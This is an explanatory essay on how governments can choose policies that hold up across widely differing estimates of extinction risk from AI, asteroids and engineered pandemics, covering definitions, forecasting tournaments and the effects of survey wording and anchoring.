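# How to make policy decisions robust to uncertain extinction-risk estimates

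## What extinction-risk figures are and how they reach policy

An extinction-risk estimate is an estimated probability that no humans will be alive by some date. Researchers have produced such estimates for asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence. Prominent people's estimates for AI range from zero to 99.99%, and people cite them both for and against costly policies such as bans and treaties. Governments have to choose among these policies before anyone settles which estimate to believe, so they need choices that would be sound across the range of estimates. Finding such choices depends first on understanding what kind of number an extinction-risk estimate is, which the public argument of autumn 2026 left badly confused.

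### The argument of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. His own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts. Coxon's drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the "p(doom)" estimates that specialists had exchanged among themselves became a matter for legislators. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something about as bad, often given with no date or definition.

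The BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, about the 10% figure. He said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quoted both remarks, but its summary said Hinton put the chance at over 10%. He had expressed similar doubts in 2023, when an interviewer asked him for a number and he laughed and offered "between naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. In August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, presented that remark alongside Hinton's own figure of 10% to 20%.

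Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, by contrast, told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A few days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). By then the subject had reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and Hinton addressed a briefing for senators on 16 September (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

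The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, straight after receiving a Fields Medal that summer, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In September he set up an institute for mathematicians who wanted to do the same. Timothy Gowers agreed to advise it because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained his thinking at length but declined to defend any particular position on the size of the risk. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asked what such forecasts are meant to achieve.

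### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Much of the confusion came from the word "doom", which covers at least three outcomes. Extinction means that no humans remain alive by a stated date. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. It need not kill anybody, because it includes a world in which people survive but AI systems hold power permanently. A global catastrophe, in most forecasts that use the term, is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Humanity could recover from such an event.

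Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% has been reported as the chance of three different outcomes. In 2025 TechSpot reported it as the chance that AI eventually takes control away from humans. In September 2026 Axios gave it as the chance of human extinction, and two weeks later Scribner, on the same site, gave it as the chance of societal collapse. If the figure is 10% and the world population is about 8.2 billion, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths (the probability times the number who would die). A 10% chance of an event that kills a tenth of the population amounts to 82 million. For a 10% chance that AI takes control, expected deaths could be anywhere from zero to 820 million, depending on what the AI does next.

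The gap is just as large when one person estimates two outcomes by one method. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used the track record of reference classes, groups of past events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI, as a starting probability. Different ways of combining the classes gave average probabilities of roughly 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070, and 16% to 26% for AI control over the resources that humans now hold. A reader who mistook the second range for the extinction risk would overstate that risk at least fourfold.

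Insiders also do not clearly separate extinction from other catastrophes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which Chivers (2026) reported under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Axios quoted Christiano as expecting that after such a loss "most people could die". That would be an existential catastrophe, but not extinction.

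People can drop an estimate's conditions as easily as its definitions. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reported Hubinger as saying that the current risk is low and that the 10% applies in the absence of proper safeguards. Hubinger's post, as Axios quoted it, gave the number without that condition. The condition matters a good deal for policy, because someone who accepts 10% without safeguards, but is 90% sure that effective safeguards will arrive in time, should put the overall chance at about 1%. That 1% already includes the expected effect of safeguards, so the danger that a policy would have to remove is the 10%.

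### What kind of number this is

An extinction-risk figure such as Hubinger's is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. It can't come from counting past cases, the way a transport authority's figure for bus crashes can, because there are no past extinctions of humanity to count. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s worked out the theory behind such numbers, in which the bets a person would accept reveal their degree of belief. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a comparison serves the same purpose. Someone who says 10% considers extinction exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten.

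The theory also requires a person's probabilities to be consistent. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to extinction within a decade must assign 90% to survival over the same period, and cannot assign 15% to extinction within five years. But two forecasters can both meet these requirements when one says 10% and the other says 0.1%, and the theory does not show which of them has read the evidence better.

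In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the odds, either from the structure of the situation, as with dice, or from a long record. His example was a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and adds the loss to his costs. Knight used "uncertainty" for one-off situations with no such record, where people can only form a judgement. By his definitions, "extinction risk" is a misnomer, at least where AI is the cause. Asteroids come closer to his idea of risk, because astronomers can count both craters and the objects now in orbit.

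Followers of Ramsey and Savage reply that a person who must act will act as if some probability were right, so they may as well state it. That is fair, but it does not make the two kinds of number equivalent. If one coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses and another, possibly bent, has never been tossed, most people would give heads 50% for both. Yet ten heads in a row would hardly change the first estimate and ought to change the second a lot. A p(doom) of 10% is like the estimate for the untossed coin. As Axios observed, inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

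For AI, the problem goes beyond missing probabilities. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024), a study of how people and AI tools reason from incomplete information, traces uncertainty to missing data, imprecise measurement and unreliable sources, and adds that some of the uncertainty in a given decision may be impossible to resolve. Policy analysts call the extreme case "deep uncertainty", in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the world works, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, defined the term roughly this way in 2003.

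AI extinction risk meets every part of the definition. Gowers illustrates the disagreement over models. In January 2025 his main argument against the danger was that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill anyone. By October 2026 he counted his earlier arguments among those that come to mind first and already have well-known answers. Probability estimates range from Huang's zero to the 99.99% given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, which Scribner reports. People also disagree over value, specifically whether extinction is bad only because eight billion people would die or also because future generations would never live. The second view can make the loss thousands of times larger.

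### How a figure enters policy

People can use a figure to signal that an issue deserves attention. Hinton defended his own figure this way in his reply to Huang, reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He said that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody who heard of a 10% chance of a crash would board the bus. People can also signal concern without a number. The statement that Hinton and hundreds of others signed in May 2023 called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability (Fortune, 2023).

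Signals can also do harm. Harford worries that AI draws attention away from nuclear war, climate change and the next pandemic, and Huang worries that frightened young people will skip college. A signal also depends partly on the number behind it. Hinton's bus argument works about as well at 2% as at 10%, but it fails at one in ten million, because people accept a higher risk than that when they board a bus.

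Using a risk figure in a calculation requires knowing exactly what it measures. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.001 times a little over eight billion people, which is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a 0.1% relative cut in a 10% risk, the expected number would be about 800,000. The result also depends on how much the work changes the risk, not on the level of risk, so a settled p(doom) would not have given Gowers the number he needed.

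Harford tells a story with the same moral, from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden. Strategists at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether that power would come from mainframes or laptops. Even a perfectly accurate forecast might not have helped the firm. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises the more basic objection stated in its title.

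The remaining use of a risk estimate is to compare it with a threshold. A government or company sets the highest risk it will tolerate and acts if the estimate is above it. Axios made an informal argument of this kind when it noted that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. An imprecise estimate is good enough if its whole range falls on one side of the threshold. A legislature that tolerates at most a 1 in 1,000 risk over a decade would act at either 2% or 20%, but not at 0.01%, and the disputed estimates for AI fall on both sides of its limit. A threshold also doesn't account for what is lost by avoiding the risk. Someone who refuses to fly can usually travel another way, but a country that forgoes advanced AI may give up new medicines, and its refusal may not stop other countries from going ahead.

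Much of the disagreement between Huang and Hinton comes from mixing these uses. Huang attacked the 10% as a measurement, which it is not, and Hinton defended it as a warning. Both can be right, because an estimate can be too unreliable to multiply by the world's eight billion people and still be a good reason to investigate the risk.

### Robust does not mean cautious

A robust policy does acceptably well across the whole range of estimates that nobody can rule out. It need not be the best policy at any single estimate. "Robust" does not mean "safe" or "cautious", though people often hear it that way.

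Suppose a town lies below an old dam. A flood would cost £2,000 million, and engineers put the chance of failure anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The town has three options. It can do nothing, lower the reservoir for £3 million, which cuts the chance of failure by nine tenths, or move everyone away for £100 million, which leaves nothing to flood. The table gives the cost of each option plus the probability of a flood times the damage.

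| Option | Expected loss if the chance is 1 in 10,000 | Expected loss if the chance is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0.2 million | £200 million |
| Lower the reservoir | £3.02 million | £23 million |
| Move the town | £100 million | £100 million |

Moving the town is the cautious choice because only that makes the disaster impossible. But it is not robust, because if the low estimate is right, the town will have spent £100 million to avoid an expected loss of £200,000. Doing nothing is not robust either, because it is a bad choice if the high estimate is right. Lowering the reservoir is robust because it costs at most about £3 million more than the best option, whatever the true chance within the range.

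The moderate option won here because of the prices. If moving the town cost only £5 million, moving would never be more than £5 million worse than the best alternative, while lowering the reservoir could be £18 million worse, so the most drastic policy would be the robust one. A policy also has to be robust to uncertainty about how well it works. The figure of nine tenths is itself an estimate, and if the fault lay in the dam's foundations, lowering the reservoir would barely help and there would be little case for doing it.

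In the AI dispute, Huang's advice on CBS to go as fast as possible, regardless of anyone else, makes sense only if the risk is close to his own estimate of zero. A permanent ban makes sense only if the estimate is high or the ban would sacrifice little, and if there is some assurance that it would hold everywhere. Other proposals depend less on the estimate. On the day his reply to Huang appeared, Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and keep a record of containment failures. Such a record would be worth having whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, provided that it costs little and companies report honestly. Even Huang, whose estimate is 0%, has said that companies should pause or slow their work if they feel it is out of control, and that laboratories without control should not ship their products.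 Someone whose estimate is 20% could accept the same rule, although the two would probably still disagree about what counts as control.

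## How the estimates are produced and how far apart they are

Estimates of extinction risk from asteroids are much closer together than estimates for AI and engineered pandemics. The asteroid estimates rest mostly on counting and physics, while the others come almost entirely from asking informed people what they believe.

### Asteroids

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often an asteroid at least 140 metres across hits the Earth. Over a semester, six undergraduates generated five million simulated asteroids with realistic orbits, traced each one over 150 years with a NASA trajectory service, and counted three hits. Three hits in 750 million asteroid-years is a 4-in-a-billion chance per asteroid per year. Astronomers have found about 10,500 real asteroids of this size, which they think is a little under half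 of the total. A full population of 22,800 would produce about one impact every 11,000 years.

Three hits is a small sample, and one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate by a third. But the estimate agrees fairly well with those other astronomers reached by other methods. Nugent and colleagues list four estimates since 2018, including their own. These lie within about a factor of nine of one another, and a figure from 1958 falls inside the same range. They conclude that the asteroids still undiscovered are probably "known unknowns", on orbits much like those already catalogued.

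An asteroid 140 metres wide could destroy a region but not humanity, and there is little data on impacts that could kill everyone. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, takes 100 kilometres as the size that would leave no safe place on the planet. No asteroid that large now comes near the Earth, so he extrapolated from smaller ones and from craters on the Moon. One formula for the number of near-Earth asteroids above a given size predicts five wider than 10 kilometres, and astronomers know of four. For 100 kilometres, it predicts a small fraction of one. Salotti's estimates of the chance of such an impact range from 3% to 30% over the next billion years, which averages between 3 in a billion and 3 in 100 million per century. The chance for the coming century is lower than that average because a giant asteroid would normally take millions of years to drift onto a threatening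 orbit.

Even here, somebody has to judge how large an impact would kill everyone. Salotti thinks people could survive a 10-kilometre asteroid, the size that struck when the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates many extinction risks, thinks such an impact would carry a high risk of extinction. One impact in 66 million years is about 1.5 in a million per century, at least fifty times the figure for 100-kilometre asteroids. The relative difference is large, but both numbers are so small that it hardly matters to a government.

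### Engineered pandemics

No engineered pandemic has ever happened, so researchers can't estimate the risk of one from past frequency. The long survival of the human genus implies that natural causes carry an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 per year, but this limit is of little help in estimating the risk from engineered viruses, which early humans never faced.

The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, one pair of specialists call the chance of extinction from an engineered organism "extremely low" though not zero, while Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the coming century. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, put it at 0.01% by 2100, about 330 times lower than Ord. Some of the difference comes from definitions. Hadshar notes that Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe,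 not only extinction, and runs to 2120, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 330.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters' figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt so far to get careful judgements on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. They refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages. The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

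The organizers could not reward forecasters for correctly predicting extinction, so they gave prizes for persuasive written arguments instead. For questions about dates after 2030, they also used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer and the most accurate predictions score highest. People who do well at this also tend to forecast short-run events well, but nobody knows whether they forecast the distant future well.

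The tournament used the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, with the deaths falling within five years. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so some people could survive. The median forecast (the middle one when all are ranked) for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

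The often-quoted finding that experts were about eight times as worried about AI as superforecasters applies to extinction by 2100. The ratio is much larger for earlier dates. The experts' median was 37 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2050, and 200 times for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). Answers also varied widely within each group. In the tournament's published data for 2100, most of the 29 AI experts' answers range from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Half of the superforecasters' answers are below 0.38%, some of them by many orders of magnitude, and a few are exactly zero.

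The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. This is a weak reason to trust the low numbers, because the top fifth of the AI experts was five people. The superforecasters also outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and superforecasters are a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

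After four months of argument, almost nobody had changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this is puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation. Their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

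The format may also help explain why the debate failed to change minds. In comments on the Institute's announcement, participants recalled slow written exchanges with teammates they barely knew. One often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The tournament therefore doesn't rule out that a different debate could change minds.

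The Forecasting Research Institute later assembled a smaller group of 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned members put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Experts and superforecasters did agree where they had past data. They made similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, and their emergency forecasts mostly continued the existing record. Astral Codex Ten observed that they disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover. Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

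### Forecasts from 2026

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in each wave. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Finding out which expert to believe would therefore leave much of the uncertainty.

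In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the probability of AI causing a catastrophe on the tournament's scale at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the experts' estimates under different assumptions about the pace of AI progress. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, their median estimates for the same three dates are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. If by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%.

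The forecasts don't support reading the difference between 2% and 10% as the benefit of slowing AI down, because progress might be slow for different reasons. Governments might restrain it, chips might run short, or the technology might reach a limit. A forecaster who pictured a technical limit would give a low risk for the rest of the century, but a law that only delayed the same technology by ten years might reduce the risk much less.

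The experts' estimate of 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for the same outcome in 2022. AI improved faster than forecasters expected in the meantime, so the lower estimate is surprising. The most likely explanation is that different people answered. Only 30 AI experts answered the tournament question. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

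Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has been putting similar questions to four leading AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly run in which each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, so the estimates can reflect recent news. On 10 September the four models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

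The individual models' forecasts for 2050 differed by a factor of five, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The forecasts also depend on the expected pace of AI progress. Each model's forecast for 2030 rose by about 42% when it assumed that AI capabilities in six months would reach a level it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Models that search the web can also find the human forecasts, so agreement between AIRO and LEAP would not be independent confirmation of either.

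### One million deaths or $100 billion

The highest recent figures come from a survey about a disaster much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds (three in this case) and can revise their answers after reading the others' reasons. Experts rated the severity of those of the 24 risks they knew about. For each, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from 2025 to 2030.

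The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate falls to about 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, but all 24 risks stay above 5%.

These numbers are higher than the tournament's, but "catastrophic" here meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. The financial threshold is much lower than the one for deaths. AIRO treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion of damage as equivalent, which puts $100 billion at about 45,000 deaths. Losses on that scale are also plausible, since the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025 alone.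 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind for the same risk, so a reader can't tell how much of the 21.5% reflects mass death and how much reflects financial loss.

The experts did not estimate an overall chance of catastrophe, and adding the 24 risks together would not give one because they overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

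### Disagreement and definition

The table compares the results, using the tournament medians that Hadshar reported. All the figures are medians except the Delphi panel's, which is a mean. The first entry listed under 2030 is for 2031 and was calculated from two of the panel's answers.

| Outcome caused by AI | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts, 2026 | about 15% | 62% | – |
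| One million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Delphi panel, 2025, on dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | – | – |
| Death of 10% of humanity | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Death of 10% of humanity | AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
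| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The highest and lowest figures for 2030 are 21.5% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 215,000. Quoting only those two would overstate the disagreement, because part of the gap comes from differences in the outcome being estimated. The AI experts' estimate for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters', which is real disagreement. The same experts' estimate for the death of 10% of humanity is about 17 times their estimate for extinction, purely because the definition changes. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is about 60 times that. Most of this last difference is probably also due to definition, because the death threshold falls from some 800 million to one million and financial losses begin to count. But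 the panel changes too, and so does the averaging method, which matters because a mean gives more weight than a median to a few very high answers.

The estimates for 2100 differ less. Estimates of the chance that 10% of humanity dies range from about 2% to 12%, a sixfold difference, and the AI models' estimates are close to those of the tournament's experts. The two tournament groups' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of eight.

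Two of the estimates seem inconsistent, because the more severe outcome was given the higher probability. Half the LEAP experts gave at least a 62% chance of an AI event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15% by that year. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance, by 2030, of an outcome with the same dollar threshold but a death threshold of 1 million. A more severe outcome can't be more likely than a milder one that includes it, but the LEAP definition doesn't fully include the Delphi one, which counts intangible harms and may count losses that build up over several events. The different averages may also explain some of the difference. Even so, policymakers should hesitate to treat either figure as precise.

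Figures also lose context when other researchers quote them. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. That was the experts' median, and the statement omits the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%.

### What a track record can settle

If experts and superforecasters still disagree after using the same definition, we can check which group has been more accurate in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's 2022 forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025.

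Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Experts also underestimated progress in LEAP. In one wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

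Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, which a general tendency to expect fast technical change would explain. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Neither group's individual forecasters beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue.

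The Institute found no correlation between how accurately participants answered the 38 short-run questions and how likely they thought extinction was. It had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates deserved more trust. The check could have missed a modest link, because it used so few questions and many were about things that change slowly. But there is also good reason to expect little connection. Forecasters build a strong short-run record by reading data well, noticing trends and not overreacting to news, usually on questions that resolve within about two years. Estimating the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 means judging events that have no data or trend, and on which nobody can build a record.

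The same limit applies to AI models. The Institute's case for AIRO rests partly on a model that matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. That result is a good reason to take the models' forecasts for the next few months seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their 12.3% estimate for 2100.

The missed AI forecasts are relevant to one part of the argument, whether very powerful AI will arrive at all. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour in every job. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The median for the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who decided after the Olympiad result that AGI was certain by 2070 might move to about 1%,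 half of the experts' median without that assumption. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist, which none of the 38 questions tested.

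## How wording and anchors move the estimates

People can give very different extinction estimates without changing their minds about the dangers. In a survey attached to the Persuasion Tournament, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When the organisers showed some examples of rare events and asked again in odds, the answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The respondents had received no new information about AI, pandemics or war in between.

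### Anchoring

Part of the explanation is probably anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift toward a number they have already seen. In an experiment described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number where it stopped. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel obviously had nothing to do with the United Nations, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

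Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust it, but stop too soon, at the first value that seems plausible. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that people who compare the answer with an anchor briefly consider whether the anchor might be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. Someone asked whether the risk from AI is above or below 50% would think of reasons for alarm, while someone comparing it with one in a million might remember past panics about technology that came to nothing. There is evidence for both mechanisms, and insufficient adjustment seems to matter most when people come up with the starting number themselves.

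An anchor can shift people's estimates even when they don't believe it. Strack and Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after 140. Their average guesses for his age at death were 50 and 67, respectively. Seeing Yampolskiy's 99.99% may therefore raise a reader's own estimate even if they find it absurd. Extinction estimates are probably more exposed to anchoring than most, because people have no record of past cases they can use to correct a bad starting number.

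### Percentages against odds

The tournament's organisers first asked 912 college graduates to answer in percentages. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time asking them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. This survey showed them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

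| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of 8.2 billion, the two answers for extinction from any cause amount to 410 million expected deaths and about 550.

The organisers switched from percentages to odds and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from these results which change made the difference. A cleaner test would use four groups to cover percentages and odds, each with and without the examples. (The group with percentages and examples would see the risk from lightning as about 0.0003%.) The organisers also put the second question to people who had already answered once, and some may have taken the repeat as a hint that their first answer was too high.

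Asking for odds could plausibly have lowered the answers by itself. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a risk as smaller when they read it as a percentage than as a frequency, so 5% seems less dangerous than 1 in 20. A respondent who wants to say "very unlikely" may choose 1% when answering in percentages, but find 1 in 100 alarming and choose 1 in a million when answering in odds. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, whereas they see odds in lotteries.

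The probability someone gives can differ from what their description of the risk suggests. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI causes extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%.

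There is also some evidence that the examples mattered. Karger's team later repeated the survey without the lowest example probabilities, and several respondents gave the lowest one left on the list. Karger wasn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk was tiny. If the latter, neither their percentages nor their odds should go into a calculation.

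The lower figures may not be the public's true beliefs, and they may not be closer to the truth. An asteroid as large as the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out hits Earth roughly once in 66 million years. At that average rate, the chance of one before 2100 is about 17 times higher than 1 in 15 million. Humanity might survive the impact, and astronomers have found most asteroids of that size, so the comparison doesn't refute the lower median, but it does show how little probability 1 in 15 million leaves for nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI combined.

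### Whether experts are less affected

Policymakers mostly cite experts and superforecasters, so it matters whether the same change of wording would change their estimates. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement of the results, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages.

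That is plausible, and the superforecasters' answers partly support it. Some of them typed percentages many orders of magnitude below 1%, so they could express very small risks in that format. But a smaller effect could still be very large. Another commenter supposed that asking for odds would lower the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Their medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, would then both be around 1 in 300,000.

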